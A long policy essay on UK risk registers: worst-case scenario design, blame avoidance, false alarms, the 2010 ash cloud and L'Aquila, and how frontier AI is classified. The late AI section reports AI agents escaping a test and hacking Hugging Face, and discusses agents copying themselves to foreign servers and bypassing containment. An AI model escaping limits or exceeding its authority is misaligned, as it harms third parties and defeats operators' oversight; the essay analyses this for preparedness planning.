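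Almost no single outcome counts clearly against a reasonable worst case. This protects honest officials from unfair criticism, but it also protects careless ones. If a forecaster expects 20,000 deaths and 457 people die, the forecast was wrong. An official who called 65,000 the worst case can say that 457 is consistent with it. If 100,000 had died, the same official could have replied that a reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely extremes.

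If officials publish the assumptions, outsiders can check the starting values and the first few weeks instead of the final outcome, as Howdon and Heneghan did. They can also check many scenarios together. If 20 of the 87 risks in the current National Risk Register had a stated likelihood of 5 to 25% over five years, between one and five of them should happen in that time, at the stated severity or worse. If none happened in one five-year period, that would prove little, but if none happened in edition after edition, officials would clearly be exaggerating. This check works only if each entry is precise enough for people to agree on whether the event has happened.

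### Critics of worst-case thinking, and a defence

The sociologist Frank Furedi objects to worst-case thinking itself. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), he argues that officials have moved from asking how likely a danger is to asking what could possibly happen. Because almost anything could happen, he says, imagination replaces evidence and fear becomes a normal basis for policy.

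Furedi's description fits some security policy better than it fits the British register, which excludes events below a minimum likelihood and gives each scenario a probability band. It fits the 2009 figures fairly well, because they had no probabilities and were based on a combination of pessimistic assumptions whose likelihood had not been considered.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more narrowly in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people pay attention to how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. He draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to avoid an unpleasant event. To avoid losing $20, the typical answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. If people respond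 to a death toll as they do to a shock, adding "this is unlikely" will not calm them much. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein argues that people swing between overreacting to catastrophic risks and neglecting them, and that officials should weigh both the size of the harm and its probability.

*National Risk Registers* (2012), by the security policy researchers Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty, argues that scores and matrices make political choices about danger look like scientific results, and that a permanent list of threats keeps a country permanently insecure. The first claim is convincing, given how freely departments can choose a scenario's severity. The second is harder to establish, because researchers would need evidence that registers make their readers feel insecure, and few members of the public read them.

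In *Worst Cases* (2006), the disaster sociologist Lee Clarke argues that officials who consider only probabilities tend to treat "unlikely" as "won't happen" and then have no idea what to do when it does. He wants them to consider what is possible as well as what is probable, because asking what could happen reveals who would be hurt and what would be missing. Covid-19 supports his argument, because officials had planned for only a small outbreak of any new disease other than influenza.

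Furedi and Clarke disagree less than it seems. Clarke needs officials to imagine severe events, and Furedi objects when imagined events become grounds for restrictions or spending without any estimate of likelihood. A government can imagine severe events without using them that way, as it mostly did with the mortuary plans in 2009. It showed less restraint in buying vaccine. On 11 May, ministers decided to buy enough for the whole population, although officials had not yet set out the full options. The worst-case figure of 65,000 was published two months later, so it can't have caused that decision, but worst-case thinking inside government probably did. Hine called the purchase insurance against a severe virus and did not criticise it.

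### Panic, trust and false alarms

Clarke argued in *Panic* (2002) that panic is largely a myth, because decades of research on fires, floods and bombings show that people rarely lose control and usually help one another. Officials still often worry that frightening figures will cause panic.

Britain in 2009 fits that pattern. James Rubin and colleagues telephoned 997 adults in May and found that 24% were anxious about swine flu and 2% were very anxious. About 38% had followed official advice such as washing their hands more often, and only 5% were avoiding people or places. This was before the 65,000 figure, but Rubin and two colleagues later examined 36 surveys from May 2009 to January 2010. The share of people worried about catching the disease never went much above a third. Hine also called the public response "calm and collaborative".

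A loss of trust is a more realistic danger. If people hear a series of warnings and nothing happens, they may ignore the next one. The clearest evidence comes from American tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries in tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent local warnings that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and injuries 14 to 32% higher. The study measures deaths and injuries rather than opinions, though it can't show what individuals were thinking.

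Other research finds a weaker effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), questioned people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996. South Carolina officials had ordered evacuations for both, but both came ashore in North Carolina. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. Residents knew that hurricanes change course, and they decided for themselves whether to leave.

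*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, describes an experiment on the effects of false alarms. Participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. They made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. When they were also given the probability of frost, they were more willing to follow the advice and made better decisions.

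None of these studies tested a national worst case. People need to take shelter as soon as they get a tornado warning, and they may get several a year, whereas most of the public doesn't need to do anything about a planning scenario. People may still mistake a scenario for a warning, particularly when a minister announces it during an emergency. In that case, the road-salting result suggests that officials should give the likelihood along with the scenario, which they failed to do in 2009, 2019 and 2020.

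*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty damages trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a single figure, for unemployment for example, while others saw it with a numerical range or with a verbal statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. The range reduced trust only slightly, and the verbal statement reduced it more. The experiments dealt with facts about the present, which are much less uncertain than a future pandemic. But they give officials little reason to keep a range secret, and some reason to prefer numbers to a vague phrase such as "reasonable worst case".

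The government now regularly surveys public attitudes to risk. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2026) covered more than 10,000 adults between late February and 11 May. It was the second such survey, and it allows comparisons with 2025 and between local resilience areas in England. The fieldwork ended two months before the July 2026 register came out, so the answers can serve as a baseline but can't show how people reacted to it. An experiment could test how people react to a published worst case. Researchers would give half the respondents only the 840,000 deaths in the pandemic scenario, and the other half the same figure with its likelihood and a milder, more probable case. They would then ask both groups how worried they were, whom they trusted and what they planned to do.

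## How blame avoidance can push a scenario up or down

Officials who choose a worst case know they may later have to defend it to a minister, a journalist or a judge, and this can influence the number they choose. Political scientists use the term "blame avoidance" for acting or speaking in ways that limit one's own blame if things go wrong. Critics of worst-case planning usually say it leads officials to exaggerate, but it can also lead a department to understate a risk or leave it out.

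### Why officials fear blame more than they want credit

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains ("negativity bias"). Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others or join the side that seems to be winning.

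Voters may not always blame governments more readily than they credit them. Governments seem to gain about as much support from expanding welfare benefits, for example, as they lose from cutting them. But people notice a larger pension, while hardly anyone notices when a barrier prevents flood damage. Civil servants face a similar imbalance. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, who found that performance data made elected politicians more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor.

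Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2010) extends the idea to whole organisations. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, Hood traces blame avoidance in how governments present their decisions and divide up responsibility.

The accounting professor Michael Power applied similar reasoning to risk management. An auditor's primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power (2004) argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* that professions, insurers and governments were putting more and more effort into secondary risks. In one of his examples, university teachers who feared complaints wrote blander references, so employers stopped relying on references and paid consultants to check applicants instead. Everyone ended up worse off, even though each teacher had acted sensibly. Power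 supported his case with examples and did not try to measure the trend.

Besides the primary risk of the flood itself, a department that owns a flood risk faces the secondary risk of being blamed if it writes "up to 50 deaths" and a flood then kills 500.

### A simple model of the safest number

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. An official must choose a worst-case death toll, $s$, for an epidemic. If the epidemic comes and kills more than $s$ people, the official suffers $u$ units of blame for each death above $s$. If it kills fewer, the official suffers $o$ units for each death short of $s$.

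Let $F(s)$ be the chance that the toll, if the epidemic comes, is no higher than $s$. Adding one death to the scenario saves $u$ units of blame if the toll turns out higher, and costs $o$ units if it turns out lower. The official should therefore keep going up as long as $u(1-F(s))$ is greater than $oF(s)$, and stop where the two are equal:

$$F(s)=\frac{u}{u+o}$$

If under-warning brings 19 times as much blame as over-warning, a planner's safest choice is the 95th percentile of possible outcomes (19/20). The public also loses more from too little preparation than from too much, because people can die for lack of a hospital bed, while a spare bed only wastes money. If the public's loss from too little preparation is four times its loss from too much, the best scenario for the public is the 80th percentile (4/5). Blame avoidance would then push the scenario up from the 80th percentile to the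 95th.

The size of that gap depends on how well experts understand the hazard.

| Hazard | Middle estimate | 80th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flood, well understood | 2.0 metres | 2.6 metres | 3.3 metres |
| New disease, poorly understood | 10,000 deaths | 35,000 deaths | 118,000 deaths |

Both rows assume a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The same incentives lead the official to overstate the flood by about a quarter and the disease more than threefold. Blame avoidance should therefore distort scenarios most when there are few past events to draw on.

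Writing a severe scenario creates problems for the official immediately, even before an epidemic arrives. The department has to ask for money and staff, and it has created a record that it knew about the risk. If it doesn't get the money and the disaster follows, an inquiry will find that record, whereas a department that never wrote the scenario can say that nobody saw the disaster coming.

Suppose each death added to the scenario costs the official $c$ units immediately, and the chance that the epidemic comes while the official is still in the job is $p$. The safest choice becomes:

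$$F(s)=\frac{u-c/p}{u+o}$$

With $u$ at 19, $o$ at 1, a 5% chance of an epidemic and an immediate cost of 0.5, this gives 9/20, the 45th percentile. The official who wanted to exaggerate now picks a figure milder than the middle estimate. If the immediate cost is 1, the safest choice is to leave the risk out, because each death added to the scenario reduces expected blame by at most 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 units, which is less than the immediate cost.

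Real blame doesn't rise this smoothly, and nobody has measured $u$ or $o$ for a British department. The useful prediction is that advisers who issue warnings but don't fund the preparations will tend to set the scenario high, while departments that must fund them will tend to set it low.

### What officials have said about influenza

Few researchers have watched officials choose a scenario's severity. Most of the evidence comes from what people said afterwards, usually to a committee already looking for mistakes.

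In March 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised the government's use of science in emergencies, and MPs debated its report that September (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011*, 2011). Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, defended the swine flu figures of 2009, which officials had repeatedly cut. He thought it better for events to turn out milder than the stated worst case than much worse than predicted. He also said that keeping a figure like this from the public would make any government nervous. The first remark could be about protecting the public, but the second is about the government's own position.

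Gavin Barwell, a member of the committee, quoted evidence from the chief medical officer, who had announced the figure of 65,000 deaths. The officer's own rough calculation had suggested no more than a thousand, but he "could hardly dissent from the bigger figure" because it was the agreed scientific one. Barwell concluded that the officer had no confidence in the number he announced, but a doctor can expect a thousand deaths and still accept 65,000 as the worst plausible case. Deferring to the agreed science may also have been right. Still, the remark suggests that even a very senior official found it hard to argue for a lower figure.

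The debate also contains the best British evidence of pressure to lower a scenario. Andrew Miller, the committee's chairman, said that the reasonable worst case assumed a fatality rate of 2%, taken from the 1918 pandemic. Two government chief scientific advisers had challenged the modellers by pointing to bird flu, which had a fatality rate of 60%. The committee heard that the NHS could not possibly plan for such a disease, so planners used 2%. Miller said the committee was greatly concerned that the figure was based on how much to spend on planning rather than on the best available evidence.

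The documented reason for choosing a lower number here was NHS capacity, not fear of blame. There was also a scientific case for leaving bird flu out, because the virus rarely passes from person to person and might become less deadly if it adapted to do so. But a local planner who saw only the 2% could not tell whether bird flu had been left out because it was too unlikely to plan for or because it was too big for the NHS. The same problem applies to the scenario of 200 deaths from a new disease, which Hallett's inquiry criticised. A department might have written it to protect its budget, or because it relied too heavily on its experience of SARS.

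### The volcanic ash that officials took off the list

In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed British airspace for about a week. The government had done little or nothing to prepare. An earlier version of the national assessment had included disruption to aviation from natural hazards, but officials removed it in 2009.

Ash from an Indonesian eruption nearly brought down a British Airways flight in 1982. The Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) reported that some earth scientists had been telling the UK government for years that Icelandic eruptions could cause major disruption, and felt that it had taken little notice. When an Icelandic eruption stranded passengers around the world in April 2010, the only guidance available was to avoid the ash, so engineers had to work out how much of it an aircraft could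 safely fly through. The disruption cost the British economy hundreds of millions of pounds, according to the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011).

It is still not known why officials removed the risk. *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'* (Smulian, 2011) quotes the committee's finding that "no explanation was provided" and its suspicion that communication between earth scientists and the government had broken down. Miller told MPs he could not find anyone who admitted responsibility. The news report *Emergency plans 'need scientists'* quotes Sir John Beddington, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, as saying, "We should have had that on the risk register." According to SASIG (2010), an aviation group, the committee asked Lord Adonis, Transport Secretary during the eruption, why Britain had been so unprepared,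 and he replied that it should ask the Civil Aviation Authority.

A cynic could call that shifting responsibility, though the authority did regulate flight safety. The deletion fits the theory that departments drop risks they don't want to pay for, but it could equally be the work of somebody shortening a long list and not knowing whom to ask. The case is stronger evidence about consequences, because whoever removed the entry apparently faced none. Deleting a risk from the assessment removes the owner whom MPs could question about it.

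### L'Aquila

The case of the earthquake at L'Aquila, in central Italy, concerns a public statement rather than a planning scenario. It is useful here because, unlike in the British cases, there is a record of what an official wanted before the disaster.

Small tremors had shaken the area since October 2008. In late March 2009 a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, warned of a strong earthquake based on radon gas measurements, a method that scientists consider unreliable. People became frightened. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, announced that the state would prosecute Giuliani for causing alarm and called a meeting of the national commission on major risks. On 30 March he told a regional politician by telephone that the meeting would immediately shut up "any imbecile" and calm people's worries, according to the transcript in Blitz Quotidiano's *Plachiamo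 gli imbecilli, la telefonata di Bertolaso prima del terremoto all'Aquila*.

The commission met the next day for about an hour. According to the minutes, it concluded that there was no reason to treat a series of small shocks as a sign that a large one was coming. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, told television viewers to go home and have a glass of wine. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 308 people.

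*Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) describes a family of three who went outside after a strong tremor. The parents followed the advice of civil protection staff and went back to bed, and they died when the building collapsed about three hours after the tremor. Their daughter slept in the car and survived.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Alexander, who knew all seven defendants, points out that prosecutors had charged them with misleading the public. Many people abroad thought the charge was failing to predict an earthquake, and more than 5,000 American scientists had signed a petition against the charges. The trial judge accused the defendants of taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso (Physics World, *L'Aquila verdict quashed*).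 In 2014 an appeal court cleared the other six and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. In November 2015 Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

The telephone call shows that Bertolaso already wanted to calm people before he heard the experts. It doesn't show whether he was protecting the public from needless panic or his department from criticism. There is no comparable evidence about the six experts, whom the courts cleared.

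Reassuring the public was also the safer choice for anyone worried about blame. Demichelis and Ongaro (2024), in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty*, note that a series of tremors can make a large earthquake up to a thousand times more likely and still leave the chance very low. If the normal chance in a given week were one in a million, it could rise to one in a thousand. An official who then ordered an evacuation would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000, while one who told everybody to relax would almost always avoid blame. Instead of doing either, De Bernardinis could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that people should leave weak buildings after a strong shock, as many local people traditionally did.

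The prosecutions changed the incentives for later experts. In Scienza in rete's *Italian geologist reflects on tragedy of 2009 earthquake*, the geologist says that many seismologists now communicate their findings differently, largely out of fear, but also because they are confused about who is responsible for what. Fear can lead experts to exaggerate a risk, but it can also lead them to stay silent or say something too vague to be wrong.

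### When fear of blame helps

Hood argues that blame can help to pin down who is responsible for what. Blame is also useful in the model, because if officials risked nothing by under-warning, the immediate cost of preparation would be the only pressure on them, and they would leave out every risk that was expensive to prepare for. The distortion comes from a mismatch between the official's losses and the public's. An official whose losses matched the public's four-to-one ratio, and who lost nothing extra by writing the entry, would choose the 80th percentile out of self-interest.

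The government's embarrassment over the ash cloud was probably useful in this way. The draft assessment for 2011 contained two volcanic scenarios, one for ash and a less likely one for toxic gas. When another Icelandic volcano erupted that May, aviation authorities had specific guidance and the ash affected British airspace only briefly. That eruption was a different event, so better planning doesn't fully explain the shorter disruption. Volcanic ash has stayed in the register. In the Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, severe disruption lasts up to 15 days during a three-month eruption, and the Department for Transport's *Volcanic eruptions* (2025) describes the safety procedures for ash as well established.

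The benefit is harder to see when every department fears blame. If they all write scenarios at the 95th percentile, planners prepare too much for everything and can't tell which risks need more preparation. If some departments write severe scenarios because they only advise, and others write mild ones because they must pay for the preparation, risks are even harder to compare.

### What might reduce the distortion

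One remedy is to let someone other than the risk owner decide how bad the scenario should be. In 2011 the Commons committee was surprised that Beddington had not been directly involved in the national assessment. It wanted the Cabinet Office to get his approval before finishing each assessment, and an independent scientific committee to review the result. Maude promised an independent advisory group in time for the 2012 edition, but departments still write the scenarios.

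An outside author has no budget to defend, so independence should reduce understatement and omission. It would do little about exaggeration, because a scientist who pays nothing for the preparations but expects to face an inquiry has the same incentive to exaggerate as the official in the first version of the model. Academics are also not always independent. The professors at L'Aquila all held important posts in the national civil protection organisation. It would be better for outside experts to estimate the whole range of outcomes, with probabilities, and for a minister to choose a point on it and formally sign off on that choice. The experts would then be accountable for the range, and the minister would be accountable for deciding how much of it to leave uncovered.

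Written reasons would help most with omissions. Miller was certain that volcanologists would have been "knocking at the Minister's door" if they had seen ash disappear from the list, but the assessment was classified. Even an internal note giving the reason for the deletion and the name of the official responsible would have given the committee a starting point. For each scenario that stays in, the department could state which percentile it aimed for, which more severe version it rejected, and whether it rejected that version as implausible or as unaffordable. Readers would have understood the 2% fatality rate for influenza quite differently if it had come with that last explanation.

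Power expected auditors who had to give more opinions to fall back on standard, defensive wording that told readers little. Departments could easily do the same with a phrase such as "challenging yet plausible", which would fit almost any scenario. Giving a percentile would make it harder to be vague, but for terrorism and other hazards without usable data, the percentile would be a guess.

Later review can make matters worse if it happens only after disasters. Inquiries then punish under-warning and never examine the scenarios that were too severe, which raises $u$ and leaves $o$ unchanged. Reviewers would also need to examine the list of rejected risks and a sample of entries for which nothing happened. Power wanted the public to accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out to be wrong. Reviewers would therefore have to judge officials on what they could have known at the time, which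 is difficult once the outcome is known.

Reviews could also supply some of the missing evidence about motive. Before a department writes its scenario, the Cabinet Office could collect anonymous estimates of the full range of outcomes from specialists and keep them sealed. Reviewers could later work out which percentile of those estimates the department had chosen. If departments that must pay for preparations regularly chose lower percentiles than departments that only give warnings, that would be much better evidence of distortion than what officials have told committees.

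## How national risk registers classify frontier AI

The UK's National Risk Register (NRR) covers only acute risks, so it leaves out AI, which the government classes as a chronic risk. The government keeps its scenarios for loss of control in a separate AI risk register, which ministers have described to Parliament only in general terms.

### AI in the British registers since 2023

The government took chronic risks out of the NRR in 2023 but still named several in passing, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "AI systems and capabilities". Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* called it a shame that officials had not updated these risks, given how serious they are. A member of the House of Lords committee on extreme risks had already criticised the British system in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*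 (2023). The member, who had joined the committee hoping to examine dangers from AI, called the system "completely deficient in assessing and planning for chronic or long-term risks", and biased against unlikely events with severe effects.

The UK Government covered AI more fully in July 2025, in four pages of its Chronic Risks Analysis that focus on frontier systems. Among other risks, it warns of biased decisions, lost jobs, lower income tax revenue and an AI arms race between countries. It also links AI to two acute risks: attackers could use it for more sophisticated cyber attacks, and somebody might use it to design a biological weapon. Both involve people misusing AI. The chapter does not cover loss of control, where the danger would come from the AI system's own behaviour.

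In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register (NRR) would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that loss-of-control scenarios were in the AI risk register of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He did not say whether the next NRR would include them.

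The next NRR came out on 14 July 2026 with seven new risks, according to Defence Online (2026). The UK Government describes them in its guide to the register:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
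- accidental damage to the gas network

None of the seven has AI as its cause, and neither does any risk that the guide lists among the most significant. The government says it monitors how AI affects the other risks, and gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate and make easier for less skilled people to carry out. Probably none of the 95 entries describes an AI system causing an emergency on its own, because the guide's paragraph on technology and AI doesn't mention one. The classified assessment might still contain such a scenario.

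### The separate AI register

DSIT set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023. Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described it as a team of policymakers and AI experts who maintain the government's AI risk register. The team assesses the risks centrally and identifies an owner for each one somewhere in government (Bhatti, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). The team depends partly on what other departments choose to report. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* "encourages" departments to keep a log of AI risks and share it, so a department that fears blame for a failed AI project can withhold the details.

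Outsiders know little about what the register contains. In 2024 a parliamentarian asked how many risks were on it. The answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), contained no number but did contain a promise that publication would begin that spring. Two years later, Jarvis told Parliament what the register covered without pointing to a published copy. Specialist risk assessments can be made public, as the UK Health Security Agency does with its own.

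Eight days after the 2026 register appeared, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, along with the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for the government. Science went to the business department, and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office did not say who would take over the AI risk register or the team that keeps it.

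The Cabinet Office is the most likely owner of the AI register, since it now runs AI strategy, but the division of work is confusing even for people who follow it closely. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) said that the prime minister had scattered technology policy across government. In September, a committee of MPs addressed the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, at two departments. If the Cabinet Office does have the AI register, the change could be useful because the department also runs the NSRA. Its officials could move a loss-of-control scenario from one to the other without negotiating with another ministry.

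### What the chronic label changes

A risk's classification determines what a planner receives. The table compares the pandemic entry in the NRR with the AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis.

| | Disease X, an acute risk | AI, a chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | One reasonable worst case, with numbers | Possible trends over the short and long term |
| Likelihood | 5–25% over five years | None given |
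| Impact score | 5 out of 5 | None given |
| Place on the matrix | Yes | No |
| Response | A list of what the country would need | Examples of policies that might reduce the risk |

The government deliberately left out the scores because it considers probability-based assessment less effective for such widespread and lasting problems. It uses workshops and literature reviews to explore possible futures instead. It also says that the policies in the last row may not represent current government policy, so readers can't treat them as requirements.

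Organisations can use the analysis to run their own workshops. The government suggests that they combine several chronic risks into a short story and follow its effects for up to twenty years. In its example, criminals use ransomware designed by AI, and companies can't defend themselves because they can't hire enough cyber security staff. Participants should start without ruling anything out as too improbable, whereas planners writing a reasonable worst case start by excluding the extremes. A company might learn a lot from this about whom to train over the next decade, but a hospital manager would still not know how many hours or days without computers to prepare for.

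The NRR also covers AI indirectly, because each risk owner must take account of chronic risks. This works when AI worsens a hazard that already has an entry, such as a cyber attack, but not when the hazard has no entry and therefore no owner.

### The case for leaving AI where it is

Much of the harm that the government expects from AI would build up gradually. For example, insurance clerks could lose their jobs and tax revenue could fall without ever triggering an emergency response. Officials could not write an NRR entry for this, because there is no event whose likelihood they could score.

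Existing risk register entries may already cover the effects of sudden AI incidents. A hospital that loses its computers has to go back to paper records, whether the cause is a faulty update or an AI system that deleted the files. Existing entries also include severe consequences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, some of the cyber scenarios added in 2026 could theoretically cause mass casualties.

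Existing entries in the risk register also cover deliberate attacks with AI. In *Cyber chief* (November 2026), the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Officials can raise the likelihood or impact of those entries to reflect this, rather than adding a separate entry, which would count the same danger twice.

Lack of evidence is a weaker argument for leaving loss of control out of the register. Britain has never had a loss-of-control disaster, and the Cabinet Office's older rules would have allowed it to reject the risk for that reason. But the government has since put disease X in the register, and its AI specialists have written loss-of-control scenarios, so they can at least describe the risk. The comparison with disease X is limited, because officials could take most of its numbers from influenza but have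 no equally close model for a loss of control over AI.

### The case for an acute entry

In July 2026, several agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to the American developer OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan what this meant for British safety policy. Narayan, who had to deal with several such cases that summer, said in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the agents had taken consequential actions "beyond what their operators intended". These were discrete events, and their harm did not take years to build up.

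The Hugging Face incident also doesn't fit either of the NSRA's methods for estimating likelihood, one for attacks and the other for accidents and natural hazards. The OpenAI agents broke into another organisation's systems as a human attacker might, but their operators had not intended it. Officials would miss this kind of event if they estimated the likelihood of cyber attacks from which states and criminal gangs want to harm Britain, and the likelihood of digital failures from past outages.

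The cause could also change the response. Engineers can deal with a faulty software update by removing it and restarting the machines. But if an AI agent had broken into a network and copied itself to rented servers in another country, restarting the machines might only let it back in. The engineers would need its developer to help them recognise its activity and the companies that own the servers to cut it off. Much of this work would be familiar to cyber specialists, who have plenty of practice at removing human intruders, but they can't deter an AI agent with the threat of prison. They might also have to ask a foreign company to switch off a system that thousands of British businesses use, and it would be better to settle who is allowed to make that request before an emergency.

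Common-consequence planning also works less well when many services fail together. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* criticised British planning because it dealt with emergencies such as power cuts and cyber attacks one at a time, and not with several that happen at once or trigger each other. If a hospital, a bank and a water company all relied on the same AI model, one fault could affect all three at once. An AI entry wouldn't solve this unless its scenario included the shared dependence. The 2024 IT outage raised a similar problem without AI, so the entry for digital failures could cover part of it.

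An acute entry would also give the risk an owner within the emergency system. The House of Lords Library notes that Britain has no AI-specific legislation and regulates AI in the context where it is used. Health regulators can therefore cover a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but an agent that escapes from its developer doesn't belong to any particular sector. The AI risk register also assigns owners, so the government could fill this gap without changing the NRR. But the owner of an NRR entry must also propose a likelihood and an impact score for publication, which outsiders can challenge.

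The government could keep AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis and add a single acute entry for a sudden loss of control, just as it treats climate change as a chronic risk and heatwaves as an acute one. The objection about counting the same danger twice is a good one against an entry for AI-assisted cyber attacks. It is much weaker against an entry for loss of control, which has no human attacker and where the response would depend heavily on the developer. The government has already accepted the need to prepare. In October, Narayan announced a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Those specialists will need some idea of how large an incident to prepare for, whether or not such an incident appears in the NRR.

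### Other countries

The US Department of Homeland Security published a summary of its Strategic National Risk Assessment in December 2011. It compared natural hazards, accidents and attacks, including two kinds of cyber attack, but had no entry for AI. Because the assessment is much older than today's frontier systems, the omission is weak evidence of how American officials see the risk now.

China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI safety. But it is a general plan for organising emergency responses, not a register that scores each risk. The mention gives officials a reason to prepare but no estimate of how severe an incident to expect.

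Australia has no national risk assessment of its own, so researchers there borrowed the British method. They described their results in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article on the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They asked 64 experts in AI and governance about five threats:

- AI agents that are incompetent or untrustworthy, for example because they make things up
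- agents that pursue goals their users did not set, or exceed their authority
- misuse of AI models that anyone can download and modify
- wider access to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to build biological weapons
- loss of control by an AI laboratory, for example because a model copies itself or bypasses containment

The experts estimated each threat's chance of causing at least "moderate" harm within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it happened. The threshold for moderate harm was more than nine deaths or more than 20 million Australian dollars in economic cost. The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority, with a likelihood of 40–50% and harm of 201 to 1,000 deaths, or 2 to 20 billion dollars in damage a year. They gave loss of control a likelihood of 10–20%.

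Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the threat, thought the government's current measures were inadequate. The researchers argue that Australian regulators can deal with AI in medical devices and aviation, but that nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI. This argument is similar to the British one about ownership and doesn't depend on the exact probabilities.

### Reading 10 to 20% on the British scale

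A chance of 10–20% over five years falls in the second-highest British likelihood band, 5–25%, where the Cabinet Office also puts a pandemic. The Australian researchers conclude that loss of control is "comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence", but the two likelihoods refer to very different amounts of harm. The British one is for a pandemic with up to 840,000 deaths, while the Australian one is for any loss of control that kills ten people or costs slightly more than 20 million dollars. That cost is roughly £10 million, which would only just reach the second of the five British impact levels.

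A fair comparison would use the likelihood of a loss of control about as severe as the pandemic. If one in ten of the events the experts had in mind were that severe, the likelihood would be 1–2% over five years, which scores 3 instead of 4. If one in fifty were, it would be 0.2–0.4%, which scores 2. The experts estimated severity in a separate question. Combining the likelihood of at least moderate harm with a catastrophic outcome makes sense only if they thought nearly every harmful loss of control would be catastrophic.

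The choice of period also affects the score. British officials assess malicious risks over two years, and AI changes at least as quickly as those risks do. If the yearly risk were constant, 10–20% over five years would be about 4–9% over two, which spans bands 3 and 4. The top-ranked threat, access to dangerous capabilities, mostly concerns deliberate misuse, so British officials would already assess it over two years. Its 40–50% would become about 18–24%, and its score would drop from 5 to 4. These conversions are rough, because a constant yearly risk is a doubtful assumption for a technology that improves this fast.

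Some of the Australian categories also overlap. The hacking of Hugging Face could count as agents exceeding their authority or as a model bypassing containment. The category of access to dangerous capabilities includes cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the NRR already covers. Adding the AI threats to the NRR would therefore count some dangers twice, and ranking them against terrorism would compare risks that partly overlap.

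The survey is more useful for deciding whether loss of control belongs on the register. The experts' lower figure, 10% over five years, is about 2.1% a year, or roughly 2,000 times the pre-2022 threshold of 1 in 100,000. If only one in fifty of those events were serious enough to challenge central government, the chance of such an event would still be about 40 times the threshold. Even if the experts had also overestimated the risk by a factor of ten, it would be likely enough for the British government to consider an entry.

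## Building a reasonable worst case for an AI incident

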